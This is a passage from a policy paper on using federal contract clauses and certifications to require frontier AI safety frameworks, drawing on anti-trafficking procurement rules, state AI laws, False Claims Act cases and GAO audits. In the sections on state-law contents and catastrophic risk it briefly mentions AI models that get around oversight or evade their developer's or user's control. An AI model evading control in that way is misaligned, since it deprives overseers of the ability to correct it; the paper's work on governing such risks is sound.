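The trafficking rules on recruitment, wages and housing have no AI counterpart because they respond to known methods of abuse. The nearest equivalent would be a prohibition, such as a ban on releasing a model that can plan a biological attack unless certain safeguards are working. Neither clause supplies the contents a drafter would need to write one.

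### What neither clause covers

Both clauses cover what people do. An AI model can be dangerous even if everyone at the company obeys the law, so a framework also has to cover the model itself, which requires four elements that the clauses lack.

The first is a capability threshold, the point at which a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. The ethics clause does not need one because every bribe is a violation. But a model that finds software flaws can help people repair them or exploit them, so someone has to decide how much of that ability requires stronger safeguards.

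The contractor rules also lack pre-deployment evaluations. Audits under the ethics clause are meant to detect crimes that have already happened, while AI evaluations are meant to predict what users could do with a model or what the model might do by itself. These evaluations have to happen before release, and ideally before the developer's own staff start relying on the model.

Another element is the security of model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training. GSA's AI clause protects government data, but the weights usually belong to the developer.

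Finally, neither clause specifies when a company must delay or withdraw a product. The subject is awkward for a government customer because an agency may depend on the model. GSA's clause requires vendors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try a replacement before discontinuing the old model. A framework clause should allow a vendor to withdraw a dangerous model sooner and require the vendor to warn the agencies that use it.

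### What the state laws list

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) (2025) was the first of the three state laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

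Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork of state laws, but on the contents of a framework the three hardly differ. Each applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires a framework only from developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the developer deals with ten matters:

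1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
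7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens;
10. managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The laws differ more in what surrounds the list.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
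| Required description | How the developer "approaches" each matter | "In detail," how the developer "handles" each matter | Same as California |
| Anonymous channel for safety staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The ten matters cover three of the four gaps in the procurement clauses: thresholds, evaluations and the security of weights. They cover the fourth only in part. A developer must describe how it reviews risks when it decides whether to deploy a model, but the laws do not require it to say what finding would lead it to wait. They also do not expressly require it to say when it would withdraw a model already in use. Some companies' own policies leave this out too, according to METR's count of conditions for halting development.

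The procurement clauses require more in a few places. The ethics clause requires someone senior to be responsible, whereas the state list refers only to "internal governance practices." Illinois comes closer by requiring an auditor to assess whether the developer has designated and empowered senior personnel. None of the laws lists discipline, and none lists supplier oversight as a separate subject.

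The state rules on staff reports are more detailed than either federal clause. In California and Illinois, a large developer must send anyone who reports a concern a monthly update on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. California's SB 53 contains the same duties as the Illinois law, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these updates as an advance on it. California also forbids retaliation against a covered employee who takes certain safety concerns to a federal authority, which could include an agency's Inspector General.

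The main weakness is that "covered employee" includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a colleague has switched off a safeguard may not qualify. The ethics clause lets employees generally use its reporting channel, and a federal AI clause should do the same.

### How a federal clause would fit with the state laws

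A vendor should be able to give the government the same framework it publishes for the states. The vendor may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the public version, but under all three laws it must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full information for five years. A federal agency could ask to see the full information without making the vendor write anything new.

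The federal version would need to go further than the three state laws, which all exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. States have good reason to avoid regulating federal agencies, but a framework written only to satisfy these laws could leave out what might go wrong when the military or a spy agency uses a model. A short annex to the company-wide framework could cover any version of a model the vendor has changed for a government customer, especially one with fewer safeguards.

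Drafters would also have to avoid weakening the state laws by accident. California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a federal contract with a frontier developer. If a federal clause required vendors to keep their frameworks secret, for example, it could override California's duty to publish them. A sentence preserving stricter state requirements would reduce this risk.

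California and New York let federal rules replace their own only for incident reporting. Illinois lets a developer comply with its Act through a designated federal rule, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal clause with the same ten contents but no audit would therefore not qualify.

### The problem of weak thresholds

The law defines trafficking and fraud, so an official who has the facts can usually decide whether either occurred. No similar agreement exists on how much risk from an AI model is acceptable. A vendor could write a complete framework that covers all ten matters but never requires it to do anything, because it set the thresholds so high that its models never reach them.

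The state laws leave this possibility open. They do define the harm they are concerned with. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
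- or evade the control of its developer or user.

But each developer decides which capabilities make such an incident a "foreseeable and material" risk. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The laws may even discourage precise thresholds, because a developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, and a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one. SB 53 also gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and a justification, so it could relax a threshold and release a model the next day, before publishing the change or its justification.

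The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside standard prevented this. ARI wants stricter regulation, and some of those changes may have been sensible responses to new evidence. Still, its complaint shows a gap in requiring developers only to have a framework, because nobody has to find that the framework is good enough.

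Coglianese and Lazer argue for planning duties in uncertain fields like this one, which answers part of the objection. If the government already knew the right threshold for dangerous biological knowledge, it could require that threshold directly. Waiting for agreement on the threshold would leave vendors with no duty while models improved.

The government can also define terms after imposing a duty, as it did with the trafficking clause's list of recruitment fees. AI frameworks could develop similarly, as officials compare several companies' thresholds and learn which are too loose or too vague. The comparison is imperfect because the government had already decided that all recruitment fees were wrong, whereas it has made no such decision about, say, a model that gives a trained biologist modest help with a pathogen.

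The reply justifies requiring a plan, but not letting the vendor be the plan's only judge. Meat processors choose many of their own limits, but inspectors can test the meat. An official who discovers a fraud can ask why the company's controls missed it. With catastrophic AI risks, the equivalent evidence might be the catastrophe itself. A planning duty should therefore work fairly well for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but much less well for one that wants the least demanding plan it can get away with.

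A contract clause could make weak thresholds harder to hide without settling how much risk is acceptable. It could require vendors to state what test result would count as reaching each threshold, and why they think models below that level are safe enough to release. It could also adapt the Sentencing Guidelines' rule that a failure to follow industry practice counts against a compliance program, by requiring vendors to explain any threshold or safeguard clearly weaker than those of other covered developers. This comparison would not help if the whole industry lowered its standards.

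A stronger solution is for the government to set minimum standards. In May 2026, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which would direct the state's AI office to set them by July 1, 2028. Frameworks would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk," and the office would review its rules every year. "Unreasonable" is no more precise than "acceptable," but a regulator would decide what it meant, and regulators do not earn money from early releases. A more modest State Senate bill would have an outside verifier report each year on whether a developer had followed its framework and where the framework needed to be clearer and more detailed.

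A federal agency has no finished standard to copy today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposal for national rules, found that the proposal specified its override of state law in far more detail than its threshold definitions and measurement methods. The institute concluded that most of what the system would need to function did not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. A framework clause should therefore start with clear reasons and testable thresholds, and leave room for official minimums later.

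### Proposals to use federal contracts

Several researchers have proposed using government purchasing to make AI safer, but the closest proposals call for something other than a frontier safety framework. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, examines how procurement rules could make suppliers follow best practices in AI development. It points out that federal buying power has effectively turned the government's cybersecurity framework into a standard that other governments and industries use. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that procurement standards could require companies to meet set benchmarks for risk assessment.

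*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes procurement as a possible middle ground between an industry-wide mandate and government inaction. It recommends that federal buyers require frontier AI companies to carry explicit insurance for AI-related risks. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to check whether a company's thresholds are sensible, so this condition could support a requirement to have a safety framework. The main limit of any contract rule, which the paper acknowledges, is that some frontier developers do not sell to government agencies.

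Large developers have mostly focused on general legislation. OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism," according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress have released a discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act," under which the federal government would license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026).

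The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which suggests that a contract clause with similar contents would not surprise the main vendors. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate. But a company that supports one public law may not welcome a separate federal version, particularly if agencies interpret it differently.

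Opposition to a framework clause is harder to document, because the public argument has been about GSA's AI clause. The Foundation for American Innovation's comment on the March draft, *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, supported secure procurement but warned that badly structured terms could reduce the number of suppliers and force companies to make separate products for the government. A framework that covers the whole company would largely avoid the need for separate products. It could still deter a developer with few federal sales, because a safety program might cost more than those sales are worth.

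The digital rights group EFF was concerned instead about the March draft's limits on vendors' safety guardrails. That is an argument against giving agencies control over a vendor's safeguards, and a framework clause could address this concern by protecting them. The people who care most about AI safety may find such a clause too weak. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* welcomes developers' expertise but argues that government must ultimately set the standards, because companies that benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them.

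### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an illustration that no agency or legislator has proposed. It would apply to developers that meet the compute or revenue test, and other paragraphs would cover certification, government review, incident reports and penalties.

The developer shall publish and follow a frontier safety framework for its advanced models. At a minimum, the framework shall:

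1. name a senior official with the staff, computing power and authority to carry it out, including the authority to delay a release;
2. set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for loss of control, and state what test results would show that a model has reached each one;
3. require tests against those thresholds before the developer releases a model, uses it extensively inside the company or supplies an agency with a version that has fewer safeguards;
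4. set security measures for model weights that become stricter as capabilities increase, and apply them to cloud hosts and other suppliers with access;
5. state when the developer will delay, restrict or withdraw a model, and how it will warn the agencies that use it;
6. give everyone who works on advanced models, including suppliers' staff, an anonymous way to report concerns, and forbid retaliation;
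7. require a review every year and after any serious failure, with a written record of what the developer corrected;
8. require the developer to notify the government, with reasons, before it weakens a threshold or safeguard.

The provisions on the senior official, staff reports and annual review mostly adapt the existing procurement clauses. Those on thresholds, testing and model weights follow the state laws but require more detail. The duty to give notice before weakening a safeguard is stricter than SB 53's 30-day rule. A vendor might reasonably want an exception for urgent changes, such as replacing a safeguard that has stopped working.

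How useful the clause was would depend heavily on its wording. Here are two ways to write the rule on releasing a model:

| Weak wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|
| The developer shall take appropriate steps to reduce severe risks to an acceptable level before it releases a model. | Before the developer releases a model, the responsible official shall sign a dated record that lists each threshold, the tests used and their results. If the model has reached a threshold, or the tests cannot rule this out, the record shall list the safeguards that the framework requires and confirm that they are working. |

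Under the weak wording, the vendor decides what "appropriate" and "acceptable" mean, so an official would struggle to prove a violation. With the checkable version, a contracting officer could compare the record's date with the release date and see whether a threshold was missing. The words "cannot rule this out" cover uncertain results like OpenAI's for Astra, which a vendor might otherwise treat as a pass.

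The contracting officer could not tell from the record whether the tests were any good. A vendor could run an easy test, record the result accurately and still comply with the rule. Someone who understands AI evaluations would have to read the record too.

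## Certifying compliance

A contracting officer who cannot judge a company's safety tests can still require someone at the company to sign a statement about them. The trafficking rules use such a certificate, and a company that knowingly signs a false one may owe the government triple damages under the False Claims Act. A certificate's effect depends largely on its wording, because a court can punish a false statement only if it can tell what would have made it true.

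### What the trafficking certificate says

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the company in line for the contract must certify, before award and every year afterward, that it has implemented a plan to prevent the prohibited activities, monitor for them, and end any subcontract with a violator. It must also certify that, after due diligence, it either knows of no abuses by itself, its agents or its subcontractors, or has found abuses and taken "the appropriate remedial and referral actions." A company with past trafficking abuses can therefore certify truthfully and still win the contract.

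The phrase "to the best of the Offeror's knowledge and belief" qualifies only the statement that there are no abuses. An executive in Virginia cannot be certain that no labor broker in Nepal charged a worker a fee, so an unqualified statement would be a guess. The statement about the plan has no such qualifier, because a company can find out whether it has implemented its own plan.

The due diligence requirement is supposed to stop a company from signing the certificate without checking whether it is true. But the FAR councils left "due diligence" undefined, so one company might inspect every dormitory while another emails its subcontractors a questionnaire. Both could sign the same certificate, and an official would struggle to show that the questionnaire was inadequate.

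The certificate also omits part of what Congress required. The councils' explanation in the Federal Register says that the 2013 statute requires a company to certify that it has implemented a plan and is in compliance with it. The FAR wording covers only implementation. A contractor that set up a reporting hotline and later stopped answering it would find the FAR version easier to sign than one that also covered compliance.

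Covered subcontractors give the same certificate to the company that hires them, on the same schedule. The councils dropped a proposal to require subcontractors to hand over their plans before award. A prime contractor's certificate may therefore rest partly on certificates from subcontractors whose plans it had not read when it hired them.

The ethics clause requires no such certificate, so no executive has to sign each year that the code and controls exist or work.

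### How a false certificate creates liability

The False Claims Act covers false claims for federal money and false statements that matter to those claims. A company that violates it owes triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim. A private whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Whoever sues must show that the claim or statement was false, that the company knew it was false, and that the falsehood was material, meaning it could influence payment.

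**Falsity.** A company makes an express false certification when it falsely states that it met a requirement. Courts also recognize implied certification, in which a company submits a bill without disclosing a violation. The U.S. Supreme Court limited this theory in *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), holding that silence can be fraudulent when a company's bill makes specific representations about the goods or services and the undisclosed violation makes them half-truths. A Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health program for poorer patients, for therapy by staff who mostly lacked the required licenses. Its billing codes named particular kinds of therapy, which implied that qualified people provided it.

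Knowledge under the False Claims Act includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake. In a 2023 case about pharmacy prices at the supermarket company SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that the test is what the company itself believed, not what a reasonable company might have believed. An executive who certifies compliance to the best of their "knowledge and belief" is therefore not protected if they avoided asking questions or had an email describing the problem. But it is harder to prove that someone shirked a duty to inquire when that duty is vague.

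The Supreme Court called the materiality test demanding. Labeling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive, and the government's right to refuse payment is not decisive either. Minor violations are not material. If officials pay a claim in full knowing that the company broke a rule, that is very strong evidence that the rule was not material.

This last point should worry anyone designing a new certificate, because a company accused of signing a false one can question whether the agency ever read it. GAO found anti-trafficking certificates missing from contract files, and a contractor could use such a gap to argue that no payment decision depended on the certificates.

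### The trafficking cases so far

No public False Claims Act case appears to have depended on a false trafficking-plan certificate in the more than 11 years since the rule took effect. Courts initially seal whistleblower suits, so some cases may not be public yet. Jones Day's *Recent Qui Tam Actions Predicated on Human Trafficking Allegations* (2021) describes the two closest cases. Both involved work in Kuwait under contracts that predated the compliance-plan requirement.

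The first concerned ManTech, which had an Army contract worth up to $2.85 billion to maintain mine-resistant vehicles. Former mechanics alleged that it took their passports, failed to get them work visas and threatened them with large fees if they left early. In *Hawkins et al v. ManTech International Corporation et al* (2020), a federal district judge in Washington found it plausible that the trafficking duties were material. The contract required ManTech to report violations and listed withheld payments among the sanctions. But she dismissed the fraud claim based on trafficking because the mechanics had not identified any statement to the government that was misleading in light of the alleged abuses. They had never seen the company's invoices or certifications.

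The other judge was more generous to linguists who made similar allegations against their employer, Global Linguist Solutions. The court inferred that the company had implicitly certified its compliance, given the government's zero-tolerance policy on trafficking. An annual certificate would make this inference unnecessary, since it is the kind of specific statement the mechanics lacked. The certificate would help a whistleblower more if employees could read it.

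Neither suit has succeeded. In August 2025, the judge ruled for ManTech without a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *ManTech International Stops Whistleblowers’ Trafficking Claim* (2025). The mechanics appealed. The Human Trafficking Legal Center (2026), which filed a brief on their side, argues that the judge should have let a jury weigh the evidence instead of deciding herself that ManTech had not coerced them. The linguists' suit failed a month later because their claims of small-business contracting fraud relied on information that was already public, and they appealed too. A certificate would not have solved either problem, because it can supply the false statement but someone still has to prove the facts that make it false.

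### Cybersecurity settlements

Statements about cybersecurity have led to much more enforcement. Defense contractors that handle sensitive information must apply a published list of security controls and score themselves against it, so investigators can check a company's statements against specific requirements.

LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 for cybersecurity compliance, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors later scored it at −170 on a scale that goes down to −203. In June 2026, the company agreed to pay $507,144 to settle the False Claims Act case. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*, the case began with the government's assessment and involved no whistleblower.

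Two larger settlements date from 2025. Health Net Federal Services and its parent company agreed to pay $11,253,400 over allegations that Health Net falsely certified its cybersecurity compliance while administering health insurance for military families. Morse Corp, an Army and Air Force contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million. According to Cantrell, Cullinan and Farrell, the Justice Department alleged that Morse had not implemented some controls and lacked a written cybersecurity plan. An AI vendor that falsely claimed to have a safety framework would face an allegation similar to the one about Morse's missing plan.

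A settlement doesn't establish that a court would have found fraud, since companies settle for many reasons. Cybersecurity certificates refer to a detailed standard, and the government sometimes sends people to check compliance. But for trafficking, the contractor decides how much to check, and much of the evidence is in workers' accounts of what happened to them overseas.

### Certificates about diversity programs

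The Trump administration has used the False Claims Act to enforce its policy on contractors' diversity programs. Executive Order 14173 of January 2025 revoked Johnson's affirmative action order and directed agencies to put two terms in every contract and grant. The recipient must certify that it runs no diversity program that violates federal anti-discrimination law, and must agree that its compliance with that law is material to the government's payment decisions.

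The materiality term looks like an attempt to settle in advance a question on which these cases often fail. Barnes and Gallisdorfer, two lawyers who wrote about the order, asked whether its wording was enough to establish materiality. *Escobar* suggests that the wording is useful evidence but not conclusive, and that a court would also look at how agencies behave when they learn of violations.

Executive Order 14398 followed in March 2026 with a slightly different clause. The contractor promises not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities," gives officials access to its records, and "recognizes" that compliance is material to payment, but does not have to provide a separate certificate. Koses (2026), in *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*, told GSA's contracting officers to start using the clause on April 27 and to make every effort to add it to existing contracts by July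 24. If a contractor refused, they were to consider ending the contract. The clause covers commercial purchases and flows down to subcontractors at every tier, but does not apply to work performed abroad.

GSA's officers could not fully enforce the clause's reporting duties until OMB cleared the FAR Council to collect new information from contractors. They could still demand existing records for individual investigations. A new AI certificate would probably need OMB's clearance too.

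The Justice Department has reached two large settlements over diversity practices. IBM agreed in April 2026 to pay about $17 million, according to Ward & Berry's *DOJ Announces First FCA Settlement Secured Under its Civil Rights Fraud Initiative* (2026). Deloitte and four affiliates settled for $21.5 million in August, as Rubino (2026) reports in *DOJ Announces Second Major False Claims Act*. In the IBM case, the department relied on the Civil Rights Act and the equal opportunity clause that Johnson's order once required, rather than on the new orders. The alleged conduct included tying executives' bonuses to demographic targets and, NT Lakis notes, went back more than seven years.

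A company can therefore face liability for a certification after the government has revoked the underlying rule, and under an interpretation of the law that officials were not advancing when the company signed. Likewise, if an AI vendor certified that its models were "responsible" or "unbiased," a later administration could reinterpret those words and investigate old certificates. A certificate that referred to dated documents and named tests would be much harder to reinterpret.

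### The withdrawn software attestation

OMB's secure-software attestation came closer to what an AI certificate would look like. In September 2022, OMB directed agencies in memorandum M-22-18 to use software only if its producer attested to secure development practices. A common form followed in March 2024. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attested on it that the producer built its software in secure environments, tracked where its code came from, and used automated tools or similar methods to look for vulnerabilities. A producer that could not attest to a practice could say so and submit a plan to fix the problem.

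OMB withdrew the requirement in January 2026 through memorandum M-26-05, saying that the process was unproven and burdensome and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also said that the policy had kept agencies from tailoring their requirements and had neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form, but they now decide what assurance they need.

Any AI certificate will face the same criticism. On the form, a company stated whether it followed certain practices, but it could follow them all and still ship insecure software. The common form had existed for less than two years, though, so "unproven" may reflect the form's age as much as its value. The withdrawal also sent agencies back toward separate requirements, which could mean more paperwork for a vendor that sells to many of them.

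For AI, the best answer to OMB's objection is a short certificate based on records that a careful developer would keep anyway. The option to admit a shortfall and submit a plan is also worth copying, because a vendor that must either certify full compliance or lose its sales has a strong reason to overstate its compliance.

### Three statements an AI vendor could sign

| Statement | Can someone sign it truthfully? | Could a court test it? |
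|---|---|---|
| "We have a framework" | Yes, after reading the document | Easily, by comparing it with the list of minimum contents |
| "We followed it" | Yes, with good records and a list of exceptions | Usually, if the framework makes specific promises |
| "Our model is safe" | No, unless "safe" has a narrow definition | Hardly at all |

Requiring vendors to state that they have a framework is worthwhile because it adds almost no burden and would catch a company like Morse. It would change very little for developers that already publish frameworks. A vendor could truthfully sign the statement while ignoring every test in its framework.

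The government most wants to know whether a model is safe, but an honest company official could not sign a statement that it is. Tests can be inconclusive, as OpenAI's were for Astra. With no agreed level of acceptable risk, a court would have to choose between experts, and federal courts have disagreed over whether a sincere professional judgment can be "false" merely because other experts reject it. These problems would probably deter cautious companies from signing, but not careless ones. The vendor could instead certify what its tests found, for example that a model did not reach the framework's biological weapons threshold in the tests listed. That is a claim about what happened, which can be checked against the test records.

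The statement that the vendor followed its framework is the most useful of the three because it covers the company's own conduct, for which the company has the evidence. California's SB 53 already makes a version of this statement enforceable by prohibiting large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A federal certificate would add a named signatory, triple damages and a reward for whistleblowers. It would also include the kind of promise of compliance that Congress wrote into the trafficking statute but the FAR left out.

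The difficulty is that an unqualified "we followed it" is likely to be false at any large developer. Someone will have filed a report a day late or skipped a minor step. Materiality should protect the company from liability for lapses like these, but its lawyers may not want to rely on that. A workable certificate needs room for exceptions, and it needs to define the checking that the FAR councils left open. It might read as follows, again purely as an illustration:

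The responsible official certifies that

1. the developer has published a framework that contains every required element;
2. for each model listed, the developer completed the tests and applied the safeguards that the framework required before release, except as described in the attached list;
3. the official has read the release record for each model, and has asked the heads of testing and security in writing whether they know of any departure from the framework;
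4. to the best of the official's knowledge and belief after those steps, the list of exceptions is complete.

Only the last statement depends on the official's belief. The others concern documents and events that the official can check, and an investigator could compare those statements with the release records and the written answers. The official would sign before award and every year, as contractors do under the trafficking rules, and again when the vendor supplies a major new model. With only a yearly certificate, an agency could use a new model for months before anyone had signed a certificate covering it.

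Congress should expressly authorize the certificate, because federal law bars new certification requirements from the FAR unless a statute imposes them or the Administrator for Federal Procurement Policy approves a written justification.

### Where fraud law would fall short for AI

The False Claims Act would work best for the models that an agency buys. If a vendor lied about testing the model behind an agency's chatbot, the government could argue that it would not have paid if it had known the truth. A lie about a more powerful model that the company uses only internally is harder to connect to any payment, even if that model is the more dangerous one. The contract could say that compliance across the whole company is material, but after *Escobar* a court would want evidence that agencies treated it as material.

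Agencies might also make materiality harder to prove if they keep paying vendors that disclose serious lapses. Suppose a vendor lists a skipped cyberweapons test as an exception, and the agency keeps paying because its staff depend on the model. The vendor has not committed fraud, because it disclosed the lapse. But if another vendor hides the same lapse, its lawyers will cite the first case as evidence that the government does not care about such tests. Agencies would need to respond to serious exceptions, at least by demanding a correction before renewing the contract.

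Low prices are another problem, because triple damages on a $1 OneGov deal come to $3, although the penalty for each false claim would still apply. A developer that signed a false certificate could be liable even if a reseller sent the invoice, because the Act also covers anyone who causes a false claim or makes a false statement material to one.

The state laws already put pressure on developers to keep their promises vague, and a federal certificate would add to it. That is a reason to settle the framework's minimum contents, including the test results that count as reaching each threshold, before asking anyone to certify that the company followed it.

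## Collecting and checking the plans

Under the trafficking clause, a contractor certifies that it has a compliance plan but sends the plan to the contracting officer only if the officer asks for it, which officers rarely do. When auditors collected the plans themselves, they found that most were incomplete and some contractors had none.

### Why the plan stays with the contractor

One commenter on the 2013 proposal wanted agencies to see bidders' plans before choosing a winner, so that contracts would go to the companies most likely to avoid abuses. The FAR councils replied in the Federal Register that the statute requires a company to disclose its plan only on request. The State Department later asked its bidders for more than this minimum.

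Another commenter wanted every agency to score bidders on their compliance programs. The councils refused because agencies are supposed to tailor their scoring to each purchase and use factors that help distinguish the bids. An agency may still score the plans when it thinks they would reveal an important difference between bidders.

Limiting the burden on companies and agencies was a large part of the councils' reasoning. They said they had implemented the law "in the least burdensome manner." When a commenter proposed government-wide audits and unannounced interviews with workers, they answered that agencies could already do both but often lacked the resources. They also declined to make companies pass recruiting papers, signed employment contracts and training materials up the supply chain, because of the paperwork this would create.

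Two commenters objected to relying on companies to disclose their own failings and asked for independent verification. The councils pointed to workers' reporting channels, legal protection for whistleblowers, and the enforcement agencies that can help a contracting officer. These safeguards mostly take effect after someone notices a problem, while reading the plan could reveal a weakness earlier.

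The councils require prime contractors to review the plans of subcontractors that are too far away to monitor directly. The rule does not require contracting officers to read a prime contractor's plan, even though an officer in Washington is often just as far from the prime contractor's work.

Still, having contractors submit plans only on request could be efficient, because officers could ask for the plans on risky contracts and spend no time on the rest. This works only if officers know which contracts are risky and ask for those plans.

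### What GAO found in 12 contract files

For its July 2024 audit, GAO chose three contracts each from the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The agencies had awarded them in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, for amounts from about $637,000 to $590 million. GAO looked for overseas work worth more than $550,000, the threshold at the time for requiring a compliance plan, in countries or types of purchase with a known trafficking risk. All 12 contracts required a plan.

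| Step | Contracts, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The solicitation and contract included the trafficking clause | 12 |
| The solicitation included the provision requiring a certificate | 7 |
| Officials obtained every certificate due, on time | 4 |
| Officials had requested the plan | 1 |
| GAO received a plan | 6 |
| The plan contained all the required elements | 2 |

The government did best at the step that needed the least thought, which was putting the trafficking clause into contracts. USAID officials said their contract-writing software puts the clause into every contract but adds the certification provision only where the contract's value and location call for it. They thought this extra step might explain why the provision was sometimes missing, and they blamed human error for the missing certificates. Homeland Security suggested that its contracting officials' workload was a factor, while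 Defense and State gave no explanation.

One USAID contractor with a deficient plan had put its trafficking material into a plan on gender equality, which contained the company's certificate but none of the required elements. Three other plans each lacked at least one element, such as the recruitment and wage plan or the procedures for preventing abuse by subcontractors. The contracting officer had already reviewed one of these three, which came from a subcontractor, and concluded that it met every requirement. Officials can therefore miss a gap even when they are checking a document against a list of five items.

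The government required a plan for all 12 contracts, but GAO could confirm a complete one for only two. Some of the other ten contractors may also have had one. Officials on six contracts had never asked for the plan and did not supply it when GAO requested it, so the government could not tell whether those plans were good or even existed.

Officials reported monitoring seven contracts in other ways, such as interviewing workers or observing work sites, and on five contracts they had discussed the trafficking rules with the contractor. A site visit can reveal abuses that a plan would not mention. But a written plan would have been most useful to officials on three of the seven construction contracts in the sample, where they said that local security conditions or limits on movement made such visits difficult.

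### Why officials did not ask

At least one official on every contract told GAO the trafficking risk was low. Some cited the workers' background checks or security clearances. Others said the workers were American or local citizens rather than migrants from a third country, or that the work took place on a guarded compound.

These clues are sensible, but they can mislead. GAO pointed to a food service contractor on military installations in Kuwait between 2015 and 2017. Military investigators confirmed that, despite the guards at the gate, the contractor had underpaid workers, withheld their passports, charged them excessive recruitment fees and housed them in substandard conditions.

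The agencies had given their contracting officials little help in judging risk. In 2019, OMB encouraged agencies to analyze their spending and tell these officials which purchases were most vulnerable. Defense, State and Homeland Security began the analysis, but none ranked its risks as high, medium or low. USAID did not do it. Contracting officials from all four agencies said they did not know whether their agency had identified any risky categories.

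On six of the contracts, officials also worried that requesting the plan before award could deter bidders or slow the purchase. But officials at all four agencies saw benefits in asking for it, because a company that has to hand over its plan early is more likely to understand its duties, and an official who has the plan can hold the company to it.

GAO reported in 2014 that acquisition officials at Defense, State and USAID did not always know their anti-trafficking responsibilities, and in 2021 it reported similar findings for Defense. By 2024 most officials knew how to report an allegation, and 22 of the 27 GAO asked had taken the specialized training. But ten of those 22 took it only after GAO contacted them, or because of that contact.

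### What the Inspectors General found

Two agencies' own auditors had already reached similar conclusions. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of State Actions To Prevent Unlawful Trafficking in Persons* (2022) covered overseas contracts for security, construction and household services. The office checked a statistical sample of 80 of the 329 contracts and found the trafficking clause in all 80.

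The auditors then chose 16 of the 80 for closer study, favoring those with signs of higher risk, such as migrant labor or contractor-provided housing. They asked for all 16 compliance plans and received 13. One contractor said it had not written a plan because the contract did not list one among the documents it had to deliver. Another could not find its plan. In the third case, it was unclear whether a plan existed.

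None of the 13 plans met all of the auditors' criteria, but that result depends partly on how strict the criteria were. The auditors required each plan to suit the particular contract and to state how many non-US citizens would work on it. No plan did either, and most were general company policies. A contractor could dispute both criteria, because OMB allows company-wide plans and the clause treats the number of non-US citizens only as a factor in judging a plan. GAO was more lenient, and one of the two plans it counted as complete was a parent company's policy with nothing specific to the contract.

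State Department OIG found that five of the 13 plans met all the criteria other than those two, a share close to GAO's two out of six. Only eight of the 13 described an awareness program, and only seven had a recruitment and wage plan.

State's monitoring was weak too. The department required each contracting officer's representative, who oversees the daily work, to prepare a strategy for detecting trafficking. Representatives on 15 of the 16 contracts had not prepared one, and on 12 contracts they had not monitored for trafficking at all. A representative in Pakistan thought housing rules did not matter because all the workers were Pakistani. He did not know that the contractor was housing more than 30 of them and deducting the rent from their wages. He would have learned about the housing from a complete compliance plan.

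State's procurement office told the auditors that officials should request and review the plans, but that instruction was in neither the FAR nor the department's written guidance, so the representatives had a partial excuse.

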